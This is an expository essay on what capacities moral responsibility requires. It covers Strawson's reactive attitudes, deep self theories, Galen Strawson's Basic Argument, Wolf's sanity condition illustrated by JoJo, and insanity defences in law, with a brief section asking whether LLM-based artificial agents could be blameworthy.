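# What Capacities an Agent Needs to Be Responsible for Its Actions, and Whether Artificial Agents Can Have Them

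## What it means to be responsible for an action

An agent is morally responsible for an action when it would be fitting to praise or blame the agent for it. Most adults are responsible for most of what they do. Babies, dogs and falling trees are not, though all of them can do harm, and philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say what adults have that the others lack. They usually answer with a list of capacities: knowing what one is doing, controlling it, weighing reasons, and perhaps grasping that other people matter. The lists differ, most visibly in how they apply to hard cases such as people who learned as children to value the wrong things. More recently, the same question has come up about computer systems that choose and carry out actions.

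### Causes, liability and blame

A storm that tears off a roof is responsible for the damage only in the sense that it caused it. This is causal responsibility, and nobody resents the storm. Legal responsibility is a matter of who has to answer in law when something goes wrong. A company that sells a faulty kettle may have to pay the customer who got burned, even if everyone who worked on the kettle took proper care; Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, thinks it "almost undeniable" that English private law does not make moral culpability a condition of having to compensate. Moral responsibility is what a thief has for taking a stranger's wallet. The stranger has someone to blame, whether or not the police ever take an interest. (People also say that instructing the jury is the judge's responsibility, but there the word just names a duty.)

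Someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (revised by Matthew Talbert in 2024) gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame for it. A small child who flipped the switch would escape blame for a different reason: the child does not yet have the general capacities that someone needs to be a candidate for blame.

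### Resentment and its relatives

In the early and middle twentieth century, a popular view explained blame by its effects. Moritz Schlick, a leading logical positivist, held in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom to punish or reward to get the intended effect. To be responsible in this sense, an agent needs only motives that incentives can change, and a trained dog has those. The view also has trouble explaining why it is wrong to blame someone known to be innocent when doing so would have good results.

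P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, took up the complaint that the good effects of blame are not the right sort of basis for blame as people understand it. He set aside punishment and official condemnation and looked at what people feel when they deal with one another. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him far more in the second case. Likewise, you feel grateful to someone who meant to do you good, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit you.

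Resentment and gratitude are the standard examples of what he called reactive attitudes. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, defines these as attitudes that respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, such as a bystander feels on seeing the contemptuous man tread on your hand. Guilt is the same kind of response to one's own conduct. All these attitudes rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard. On this account, to hold someone responsible is to make that demand of him and to be prone to these feelings when he flouts it.

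### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson then asked what makes resentment go away, and sorted the pleas people make on a wrongdoer's behalf into two kinds. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" show that the injury did not express the ill will it seemed to express, but he still counts as a responsible agent. "He's only a child" presents him as someone to whom the ordinary demand for regard does not sensibly apply. Gary Watson, another philosopher in this tradition, later gave the two kinds of plea their standard names. A guest who knocks over a vase because somebody shoved her has an *excuse*, which removes blame for one action. A toddler who knocks over the vase has an *exemption*, which takes the agent out of the class of responsible agents. An exemption can be partial, since a ten-year-old can be responsible for hitting his sister but not for signing a loan agreement.

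People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those they exempt. They treat, train, manage or avoid the person. They may still feel fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. As Strawson put it, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him." Some cases are less clear. When people say "He wasn't himself" of someone under great strain, they suspend their ordinary attitudes only for a while.

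Strawson's list of exempt agents was rough and now looks dated. It put "a hopeless schizophrenic" next to the child without trying to say which abilities the illness takes away. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports the philosopher Jules Holroyd's objection that an account which bases responsibility on existing practice is poorly suited to including the perspective of the neurodivergent people whom the practice leaves out. This is a more specific form of an older worry. If a community's practice of blaming alone determines who is responsible, it is hard to see how the community could be wrong about whom it blames or exempts. R. Jay Wallace, who accepts that facts about responsibility depend on the practice, answers that people can criticise parts of the practice by its own standard of fairness. This is a reasonable answer, but it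 requires explaining why blaming a particular agent would be unfair, and that requires an account of what the agent cannot do.

Failing to use a capacity is different from lacking it. A driver with good eyesight who is looking at her phone has the capacity to see the red light but doesn't use it, while a blind pedestrian at the same junction lacks that capacity. Blame nearly always falls on people in the driver's position. A thief, for example, uses his capacities to plan and choose, but not his capacity to take the owner's interests seriously. If responsibility required using that last capacity, hardly any wrongdoing would be blameworthy, because people who use it mostly don't steal. Theories of responsibility are therefore primarily about what an agent is able to do. This makes them hard to apply, because an ability that someone never uses looks from the outside much like one he doesn't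 have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001) explains that Aristotle thought an agent deserves praise or blame for an action only if it originates in the agent and the agent is aware of what he is doing. Philosophers now call the requirement of awareness the epistemic condition, and most of them loosen it to include what the agent could and should have known. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial has a good excuse, since she could not have known what was in it, but a nurse who never looked at the label does not. A patient with advanced dementia who picks up the syringe may be unable to understand any label, and that inability would exempt the patient from responsibility rather than excuse a single mistake. Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to be as cruel as his father and sees nothing wrong with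 it, raises the question of whether these distinctions also apply to ignorance of right and wrong.

### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, so that at any moment only one future is possible. If it is true, sufficient causes of every choice existed before the chooser was born, and incompatibilists conclude that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Compatibilists deny that this follows. Many of them, following Hobbes and Hume, have argued that compulsion takes away freedom but causation does not, since a man whose choices have causes can usually still do what he chooses, unlike a man in chains. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt added an example in which someone seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will interfere with Jones's thinking at the first sign of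 reluctance, but Jones does it for his own reasons and Black never intervenes. Critics reply that Black must have some way of foreseeing Jones's decision, so the example either assumes determinism, which begs the question, or leaves Jones an alternative. Doing as one chooses is still not enough for responsibility, since a victim of brainwashing also does as he chooses. Most of the theories that compete over cases like JoJo's are compatibilist attempts to say what else an agent needs.

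Strawson's own argument for compatibilism was shorter. People excuse the clumsy man because he meant no harm, not because his step was determined, and people in a deterministic world could still mean harm. Likewise, people exempt the child because the child cannot yet take part in adult relationships, not because of determinism, and not everyone can be abnormal in this respect. Strawson also thought that people are too deeply committed to such relationships to give up resentment and gratitude because of a theory. The best reply is Paul Russell's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an incapacity can matter without being abnormal. Determinism might show that normal people lack something that responsibility requires. Ruling this out would require knowing exactly what the child lacks, and "Freedom and Resentment" offers only hints about that, such as a lack of "moral sense".

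### One act, three kinds of responsibility

"Morally responsible" may also refer to more than one thing. Suppose Ben's friend tells him in confidence that she is ill, and Ben repeats it over dinner with colleagues because it makes a good story.

The act shows that Ben is indiscreet and cares more about amusing the people at the table than about his friend. Judging him this way treats the act as *attributable* to him, that is, to his character or values. He is also *answerable* for the act, because we can ask him to justify telling the story instead of keeping quiet. We couldn't sensibly ask him to justify his height, which he could at most explain. And because his friend had a claim on his silence, she can fairly hold him *accountable* by resenting him, demanding an apology and no longer confiding in him.

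Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). He was replying to Wolf, who had argued that tracing a bad act to the agent's own values establishes only a superficial sort of responsibility. Watson thought such judgements were deep. As Levy summarises him in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, someone is responsible for an action in the attributability sense if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. But Watson agreed with Wolf that accountability requires more. Holding people accountable exposes them to demands and sanctions, so one must ask whether they had a fair chance to meet the demands.

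David Shoemaker distinguished answerability as a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). He later matched each kind with its own emotions and capacity, a scheme summarized in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018). Admiration and disdain respond to a person's character, so they fit only agents with a reasonably stable set of cares and commitments. Regret and disapproval respond to a person's judgement, so they fit agents who have some access to the reasons for and against what they did. Anger and gratitude respond to how much regard a person shows for others, so they require empathy. Shoemaker holds that an agent can have any of these capacities without the others, and that this explains why people have such mixed feelings about agents at the edge of the moral community. He argues that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities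 have a character and can feel for other people but have trouble weighing reasons, so it makes more sense to be angry with them or grateful to them than to press them for a justification.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, and that everything else is a matter of how serious the failing is. She argues first that if people were responsible for any trait that explains how they behave in moral matters, then people with obsessive-compulsive disorder would be responsible for their compulsions. But nobody calls such a person a coward for being unable to leave the house, and she thinks this is because the person is not answerable for it. Her second argument uses Shoemaker's own example of George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every year and misses her hints that she dislikes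 them. Martha is quietly disappointed, and Shoemaker counted this as a case of mere answerability, in contrast to one where George has affairs and Martha comes at him with a golf club. Smith asks us to suppose that Martha loses patience over the carnations and tells George how much she resents them. She argues that George cannot have acquired a new kind of responsibility, because nothing about him has changed.

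This is a strong objection to the 2011 paper, which defined accountability largely by the sanctions that other people impose. It has less force against the later version, which distinguishes the three kinds of responsibility by what the agent himself is able to do. The dispute then depends on whether some people have one of the capacities and lack another. If Shoemaker is right about adults with intellectual disabilities, Smith has to say that anger at them is either out of place or based on some ability they have to answer for themselves. Neither position is absurd, but it would be rash to assume at the outset that the capacities always come together, and an agent may well be responsible in one of the three senses but not in another.

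### Artificial agents

An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues goals by choosing actions. Most current ones are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and behave as they want. To make it an agent, they connect it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. A user sets a goal, such as buying a train ticket to Leeds for under fifty pounds. The model writes the next step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the ticket is in the user's inbox.

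Such a system can be responsible for harm in the way the storm is, for example by buying forty tickets or deleting the wrong files. The company that runs it can be legally responsible, like the seller of the kettle. It is much less clear that the system could ever be to blame as the thief is, and some writers fear a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person or system is properly to blame. Saying that the software lacked a crucial piece of information sounds like an excuse, but only an agent that is a candidate for blame needs an excuse, and neither the storm nor the toddler is one. The next question is which capacities make an agent a candidate for blame.

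## Acting on values one endorses: the deep self view

Early compatibilists such as Hobbes required only that an agent do what she wants without anything external forcing or stopping her. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) point out in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that this is already a simple theory of the self, since it identifies the self with whichever desire moves the agent to act.

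Kleptomania is a problem for this theory. No one else forces a kleptomaniac to steal. She steals because she wants to, yet stealing may be the thing she most wishes she could stop doing. A. J. Ayer, himself a compatibilist, wrote that, unlike an ordinary thief, a kleptomaniac could resolve to do anything and "he would steal all the same". Hypnosis raises the same difficulty. If a hypnotist makes a dinner guest want to insult his host, the guest does what he wants when he delivers the insult, but it would be odd to resent him for it. Isaiah Berlin used compulsion to attack compatibilism as a whole. He asked what reason there could be, if determinism is true, for holding ordinary people responsible that wouldn't apply equally to kleptomaniacs and compulsive drinkers.

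Three papers from the 1970s, collected in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982), argue that some of the desires that move people are their own in a way that others are not. This became the standard answer, though the papers differ on which desires are a person's own.

### Frankfurt, Watson and Taylor

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt called the desire that moves someone to act her *will*. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire be her will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting it to move him to take the drug. He has a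 second-order desire to crave the drug but no second-order volition to act on the craving. Frankfurt called an agent with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton may be clever about getting what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

Frankfurt then imagined three addicts with the same irresistible physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and always loses. Because he wants his desire to abstain to win, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has no preference about whether the craving moves him to take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew it if it faded. He too would take the drug even if he wanted to resist the craving, so his will is not free, but it is the will he wants. Frankfurt concluded that he takes the drug freely and may be morally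 responsible for taking it.

Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are simply more desires. Adding one to an inner conflict just adds another competing desire, and someone could be a wanton about that desire too. Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and held that a person ends it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson replied that the commitment would then be what makes the desire his own, and that people can commit themselves to a course of action without first forming desires about their desires. This seems right, since people deciding whether to take a job mostly think about the job rather than about their desires.

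Watson's own proposal distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A mother whose baby is screaming in the bath has a sudden urge to drown it. She sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that larger ones outweigh. Hunger, anger and habit can also produce desires regardless of what a person thinks is worth doing. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that her judgement of what is best determines what she does. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal operates independently of any such judgement, and Watson thought that this, rather than determinism, is why his thefts seem unfree. A person can reject any one of her values from the standpoint of the others, but she can't reject them all at once, because she would have no standpoint left. Her values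 therefore have a better claim than her desires to count as her own point of view.

In "Responsibility for Self" (1976), Charles Taylor argued that responsibility requires *strong evaluation*, which means judging desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Someone deciding whether to have lunch now or swim first is only weighing one attraction against another, and would happily have both if he could. A soldier who is tempted to run, however, may stay because running would be cowardly, and not because he would lose something else he wants. Taylor also argued that the way people describe their desires affects the desires themselves. If a man who overeats stops seeing his struggle as one between dignity and degradation and starts seeing it as a matter of cholesterol and getting up the stairs, his wish to stop becomes a different wish. Such descriptions can be mistaken, so it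 always makes sense to reexamine even one's most basic evaluations. Taylor thought that people are responsible for themselves because they can do this, whether or not they ever do.

### The two conditions

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, treated all three as versions of one theory, the deep self view. As Faraci and Shoemaker set it out, an agent is responsible for an action just in case:

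1. her will governs the action, and
2. her deep self governs her will.

For Frankfurt, the deep self consists of higher-order desires; for Watson, of values; and for Taylor, of a character that the agent can assess and redefine. The kleptomaniac meets the first condition but not the second, and so does the hypnotised guest, as long as the hypnotist did not change his values.

A lot depends on what "governs" means. Sider, in *Wolf on Freedom*, says that one thing controls another if the first caused the second and a difference in the first would have made a difference to the second. The willing addict fails the second condition, because he would take the drug even if he came to hate it. Frankfurt agreed that the addict's will is outside his control but thought he could be responsible anyway. Anyone who follows Frankfurt needs a weaker second condition that concerns only what actually moved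 the agent. Some recent versions of the view don't even require the deep self to cause the desire. According to August Gorman's *Demystifying the Deep Self View* (2022), Chandra Sripada and David Shoemaker require only that the desire fit the content of what the agent cares about.

### Children, whims, negligence and weakness of will

The deep self view easily explains why toddlers are exempt. A toddler who bites has no opinion about whether the urge to bite should move her, and Frankfurt classed all very young children as wantons, along with animals. Slightly older children are harder to exempt on this view. A five-year-old may sincerely want to stop wanting to suck her thumb, and Frankfurt allowed second-order volitions to rest on any basis, however capricious. On his version, a child therefore stops being exempt surprisingly early. Watson and Taylor would exempt her for longer, since few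 five-year-olds have a conception of a good life or think of thumb-sucking as base.

The more serious counterexamples are actions for which people seem responsible although the deep self had no part in them. Faraci and Shoemaker include whims, negligence, and cases like Huckleberry Finn's, in which someone does right against his own judgement. Suppose a man pulls a colleague's chair away on a whim as she sits down. He didn't reflect, and nothing he values gives him a reason to do it, but she will certainly blame him. A nurse who negligently injects a drug without looking at the label may care a great deal about her patients. She wasn't acting on a desire to leave the label unread, so her deep self had nothing to govern.

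Weakness of will is the worst of these problems. Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, describes someone with a stomach ulcer who has resolved to give up spicy food and then, out of weakness, puts too much red pepper on her dinner. In a moral case, a man who has promised to drive his friends home might accept a third glass of wine. He acts against his values, as the kleptomaniac does, but his friends would be right to be angry with him. Watson admitted in a footnote that the distinction between valuing and desiring does not separate weakness from compulsion. This is a large concession, because the deep self view was meant to explain the difference between a kleptomaniac and an ordinary thief, yet it groups an ordinary thief who is ashamed of stealing with the kleptomaniac. The obvious difference between them is that the thief could have resisted, but neither condition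 mentions that ability.

### A recent defence

Gorman thinks the view is better for leaving out what the agent could have done. It is strange to offer a fact as an excuse for an action if it played no part in explaining why the person acted. For example, someone who loves an activity and would never consider giving it up may also have developed a compulsion to do it. She still seems open to praise or blame for doing it, even though the compulsion would have made her continue if she had tried to stop.

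Gorman also argues that the view makes sense of what people report about their own lives. Josh Hanagarne, a librarian with Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, wrote that he thought of the condition as a parasite and named it Misty. There is no second agent inside him, but the urge behind a tic bypasses whatever he values, plans or cares about, so Gorman thinks he is right to feel that the tic isn't his doing. The "deep" self need be nothing more than these values, plans and cares. Nomy Arpaly objected that the view would tell Lynn, a woman who discovers that she is a lesbian and wishes she weren't, that her desires are not truly hers. Gorman replies that this confuses two ideas, because Lynn's desires can be an authentic part of who she is without having the authority to speak for her when she acts.

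This answers Arpaly's complaint about authenticity, but Gorman then says that if Lynn slept with a woman without valuing or endorsing it at all, her action would be compulsive or would lack her authorisation. That doesn't seem to follow, since she might simply have given in, like the man with the wine. Gorman allows that people can be partly responsible for failing to manage an urge they disown. This is a sensible view of both Lynn and the man, but it again appeals to what they were able to do.

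Other defenders now claim less for the view. Zhang notes that most recent versions are theories of attributability only. The third glass of wine is a much weaker counterexample to these versions, because drinking it may indeed not show what the man stands for, and his friends can still hold him accountable on other grounds. However, the deep self view then no longer explains what those grounds are.

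### Where the deep self comes from

Even if the two conditions sorted every case correctly, the deep self's origins would still be a problem. Someone may step back from the values her parents and teachers gave her and ask whether she really wants them. But, as Wolf pointed out, the "I" that steps back is a product of the same parents and teachers. Adding a deeper self would only raise the same question about where that self came from.

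Watson came to accept that his own theory had this gap. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to be content, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions and also act on their values. In "Free Agency" he had denied that people value everything they have learned to want. A man may still feel averse to divorce because of his upbringing, although he no longer sees anything wrong with it. Watson's theory doesn't count that aversion as one of the man's values, but it would if his upbringing had left him still convinced that divorce is wrong.

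Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, thinks the problem has no solution. What he calls the Basic Argument, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), runs as follows:

1. Nothing can be the cause of itself.
2. To be truly morally responsible for her actions, an agent would have to be the cause of herself, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
3. Therefore nobody can be truly morally responsible for her actions.

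The second premise is the controversial one. It rests on the idea that people do what they do because of the way they are. Suppose Anna gives money to a stranger because she is generous. To be truly responsible for the gift, she would have to be responsible for her generosity. Perhaps she is, because at twenty she decided to become less selfish. But she made that decision because of the way she was at twenty, and the same problem arises for any earlier decision that shaped her, back to early childhood, when she had not yet made any. Strawson holds that it makes no difference whether determinism is true. If a random event in her brain had made Anna generous, she still would not have made herself generous.

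Frankfurt's paper already contains a reply to this objection. Roderick Chisholm had said that a free agent is, like God, a prime mover whom nothing else moves. Frankfurt asked why anyone should want to be like that, since having this power would apparently feel no different from lacking it. A person who can do what she wants to do, and can also want what she wants to want, has "all the freedom it is possible to desire or to conceive." She has this freedom however she came to have it, and someone else may even be responsible for her having it. If another person had deliberately made the willing addict addicted, Frankfurt thought that both might be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who simultaneously flick separate switches for the same light are each fully responsible for its going on.

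*It's Easy Being Free* objects that freedom of this kind is too easy to get. Someone whose desires conflict could become free by changing her second-order volitions to match her first-order desires, so the unwilling addict could become free by no longer minding his addiction. Frankfurt may well be right, in his reply to Strawson, that nobody has any use for self-creation, but Strawson's premise is about what would make blame deserved. A woman who has never wanted to create herself can still complain that it is unfair to punish her for a character that other people gave her.

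One weakness of the premise is the word "truly", by which Strawson means a responsibility so complete that it could make eternal punishment in hell just. That might well require self-creation, but it doesn't follow that people must have created themselves before anyone can fairly resent them for breaking a promise. Hartman adds, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, that common sense partly supports the self-creation requirement and partly contradicts it. People are uneasy about blaming anyone for bad luck, but they also blame a cruel man for his cruelty without first finding out how he became cruel. The Basic Argument therefore cannot simply take the requirement from common sense.

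Some philosophers think people can partly create themselves. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Agnes Callard describes the aspirant, someone who works at caring about a career, a religion or a kind of art before she can fully see what is good about it. Callard concludes that the aspirant is a cause of herself, in the sense that her new values are partly her own work. Zhang (2023), in *Your Self is Deeper Than You Think*, builds a new deep self view on this idea. On this view, a wrongdoer is accountable only if she once had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and use the ability to shape her own values. Her act need not express those values, so weakness of will is no longer a counterexample. But Zhang's examples of what the opportunity involves include a safe and stable home, proper education, affordable healthcare and a just society, and many ordinary wrongdoers have lacked at least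 one of these.

The first steps in shaping a self must still come from a self that the agent did not shape. Zhang suggests that these steps can help produce a responsible agent without requiring the agent to be responsible already, but leaves the defence of this claim to another paper. Wolf responds by requiring that the deep self be sane, instead of looking for a further kind of control.

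## Wolf's sanity condition and the case of JoJo

Whims and weakness of will are a problem for the deep self view because people seem responsible for some actions in which the deep self had no part. JoJo poses the opposite problem, because his actions come directly from his deep self and Wolf argues that he is still not responsible for them.

### JoJo

JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. Jo gives the boy a special education and lets him watch his father's daily work. JoJo admires his father and comes to share his values. As an adult he does many of the same things, including sending people to prison, to their deaths or to torture chambers on a whim.

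He easily meets both conditions of the deep self view. Nobody forces JoJo to have a prisoner tortured. He does it because he wants to, so his will governs his action. He also wholly wants to have this desire. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer, in the passage that Sider quotes, is a resounding yes. That gives him the second-order volition that Frankfurt required. He passes on Watson's version too, since power over other people's lives is part of what JoJo would calmly describe as a good life. Taylor's version might seem more demanding, but JoJo has stepped back and evaluated himself, and he may well think of mercy as base. (The mention of whims is slightly misleading. JoJo picks his victims on a whim, but he believes in ruling that way, whereas the man who pulled his colleague's chair away was not acting on any belief about how to live.)

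Wolf nevertheless thinks it "dubious at best" that JoJo is responsible. He had no control over his upbringing, and it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have become a different sort of person. The deep self view gives no grounds for this doubt, because it concerns only how the parts of an agent's psychology fit together, and JoJo's fit together better than most people's. If he lacks something that responsibility requires, it has to do with how his values relate to the world outside him.

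### The argument step by step

Wolf's reasoning runs from this verdict to a new condition on responsibility:

1. According to the deep self view, an agent is responsible for an action if her will governs the action and her deep self governs her will.
2. JoJo meets both conditions when he has people tortured.
3. JoJo is not responsible for having them tortured.
4. So the two conditions are not sufficient, and the deep self view is false.
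5. Normal adults are responsible for much of what they do, so they must have something that JoJo lacks.
6. It can't be that they created their own deep selves, because nobody does that.
7. What they have and JoJo lacks is the ability to know right from wrong, which is part of being sane.
8. So there is a third condition on responsibility: the agent's deep self must be sane.

Wolf calls the result the *sane deep self view*. For step 3, she relies on an intuition that not everyone shares. The students Faraci and Shoemaker surveyed mostly blamed JoJo, though less than they blamed a similar dictator whose childhood they knew nothing about.

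Galen Strawson could accept the argument through step 4 but not step 5. On his view, JoJo is not responsible because he didn't create himself, and neither did anyone else. Wolf has no separate proof of step 5. She starts from the practice of judges and parents, who assume that normal adults are responsible and ask only whether a particular person is mature, informed or sane enough to fall within the normal range. Step 7 is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the case against other explanations, such as the possibility that JoJo simply doesn't know any better.

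### What sanity covers

Wolf took her idea of sanity from the criminal law. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the government was persecuting him, shot dead the prime minister's private secretary, and a jury found him insane. The verdict caused an outcry, and the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Wolf accordingly defined a sane person as someone who knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

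She then generalized both halves. Knowing what one is doing is part of living in the real world, which requires that perception and sound reasoning control one's beliefs. A man who shoots at his neighbour because he takes her for a robot has lost this connection to the facts. Wolf thought that the processes that form a person's values should similarly give her a reasonably accurate idea of what matters. So she defined sanity as the "minimally sufficient ability cognitively and normatively to recognize and appreciate" what the world is really like.

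The definition requires only a minimally sufficient ability, so a sane person can have many false beliefs and some bad values, just as someone with normal eyesight can fail to notice a friend in the street. But it also requires appreciation, so being able to recite that cruelty is wrong isn't enough. JoJo meets the factual part of the definition, since he knows that torture hurts and whom he is hurting, but he doesn't meet the part that concerns values.

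This makes "insane" a strange word for him, since nothing suggests that he is ill. A woman with severe depression, meanwhile, may be sane in Wolf's sense. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) criticises philosophers for describing disability, including madness and addiction, as a full or partial absence of responsible agency. Wolf's terminology is open to this complaint because it describes a tyrant's moral blindness with a word for mental illness, which he doesn't have and many decent people do. Her argument doesn't depend on the word, and "moral competence", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's name for requirements of this kind, fits JoJo better.

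### Correcting a self one did not create

Wolf agrees that people do not create their deepest selves, but she denies that responsibility requires them to. The demand for self-creation comes from assuming that what JoJo lacks must be a further kind of control. But some requirements of responsibility may not be kinds of control: "We may need simply to be a certain way", even if we cannot determine whether we are. Sanity is one such requirement. Hardly anyone chooses to be sane, and it would be odd to call a thief less responsible for a theft because he was lucky enough to be born with a sound mind.

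Wolf does not think that being able to change oneself is enough either. Suppose a manager notices that she enjoys humiliating trainees, sees that this is cruel, decides to stop, and over some months does. Now suppose JoJo notices that he flinches at executions, decides that this is weakness, and trains himself out of it. Both have revised themselves in light of their deepest values, but only the manager has corrected herself. She could do so because, unlike JoJo, she can tell right from wrong and can therefore evaluate her desires reasonably, instead of merely checking them against the standards she grew up with. The control that the deep self view already required then allows her to act on her evaluation. According to Wolf, people who can do all this are responsible for the selves they have, although they did not create them.

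The sanity condition therefore concerns what an agent can do now, not how she came to be able to do it. JoJo's childhood explains his inability and is evidence for it, but the inability itself exempts him. Another dictator's son who had the same childhood but could see what was wrong with torture would be responsible for torturing people. A man with a happy childhood who lost all grasp of right and wrong through a brain injury would not be.

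Sider points out that a good upbringing shapes a child as thoroughly as JoJo's shaped him, and with no more say from the child, yet on Wolf's view only JoJo's took away freedom, and solely because it was morally incorrect. This looks arbitrary if JoJo is unfree because someone else formed him. Wolf thinks he is unfree because of what he can't do, which makes the difference easier to accept. Similarly, two children might learn arithmetic from teachers they did not choose, one learning a sound method that lets her find her own mistakes and the other learning nonsense that doesn't. The comparison works only if a good upbringing passes on an ability as well as correct answers. A child who has learned to say that cruelty is wrong, but can't judge a kind of cruelty she hasn't met before, would not be much better off than JoJo.

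Strawson can still object that whether the manager uses her ability to correct herself depends on a character she did not create. Wolf's argument doesn't refute this. But requiring people to have created their own character can't explain why we readily blame the manager and hesitate to blame JoJo, since neither of them did so.

### Insanity in the criminal law

Wolf borrowed her condition from the law, but no ordinary insanity defence would help JoJo, because the M'Naghten rule requires a disease of the mind and he has none. Wolf must mean "wrong" in the moral sense, since JoJo makes the laws and so probably breaks none. Some courts read "wrong" in the insanity defence the same way. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Wade v. United States* (1970) that "wrongfulness" means moral rather than criminal wrongfulness, and repeated the point in *United States v. Fresonke* (1977),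 which the legal research company Alexi excerpts. On this reading, a defendant who knew that the police would arrest him may still be insane if a delusion convinced him that he was doing the right thing.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model laws, proposed a broader test in its Model Penal Code. Under this test, a defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect left him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. According to *Rationality Was Lost on the United States Supreme Court*, half of the American states replaced the M'Naghten standard with this one in the second half of the twentieth century. The word "substantial" allows for a partial loss of capacity, and "appreciate" requires more than "know", since a psychotic man may be able to tell a psychiatrist that stabbing people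 is wrong even though the thought means nothing to him. Wolf's definition, which also uses "appreciate", is closer to the Code than to the rule she cites.

The part of the Code about conforming to the law covers people who know they are doing wrong and can't stop. Wolf's view covers them too, though not through its sanity condition, since a compulsive thief's deep self may be sane but does not govern her will. American courts have been less sure about this part of the defence. Mossman, a psychiatrist, describes how the Fifth Circuit abolished it in the appeal of a man named Lyons, as the American Psychiatric Association and the American Bar Association had recommended. Defendants there could then plead insanity only if they were unable to appreciate that what they did was wrong.

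Kansas went further in the other direction and dropped the question about wrongfulness. A defendant there can use mental illness to show that he lacked the intention the crime requires, but he can't be acquitted on the ground that his illness kept him from seeing that his act was wrong. A judge can take the illness into account at sentencing. James Kahler, who shot and killed his estranged wife, her grandmother and the couple's two daughters, argued that this was unconstitutional. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3, holding that states may decide how insanity bears on guilt.

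Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent illustrates what is at stake with two mentally ill men. One kills a person because he believes the victim is a dog. The other kills a person because he believes a dog ordered him to. The first man did not intend to kill a person, so Kansas acquits him of murder. The second did intend to, so Kansas convicts him, even if he was sure he had to obey.

| The agent | M'Naghten rule | Model Penal Code | Kansas | Wolf |
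|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes, through illness, that the victim is a dog | Acquitted | Acquitted | Acquitted | Not responsible |
| Believes, through illness, that he is right to obey a dog's order to kill | Acquitted, if "wrong" means morally wrong | Acquitted, on the same reading | Convicted | Not responsible |
| Knows it is wrong but cannot stop, through illness | Convicted | Acquitted | Convicted | Not responsible |
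| JoJo | Convicted | Convicted | Convicted | Not responsible |

Many people think it unjust to convict the second man, which supports Wolf's claim that knowing the facts is not enough for responsibility but doesn't obviously support her claim about JoJo. *Rationality Was Lost on the United States Supreme Court* argues that the M'Naghten question about wrongfulness tested a wider capacity for rational thought, one that psychosis damages. The man who obeys the dog has lost this capacity, but JoJo may reason flawlessly from the values his father gave him. The law's reluctance to excuse JoJo could have other causes, since legislators also care about deterrence and public safety, and a defence for anyone with sufficiently terrible values would be dangerous.

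### Who decides which values are sane

A condition that exempts people for having the wrong values is open to abuse. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", and Jo the First could likewise call his critics insane by claiming that they failed to appreciate the world for what it is. Wolf herself raised a milder version of this worry when she asked how we can be sure that we are any saner than JoJo.

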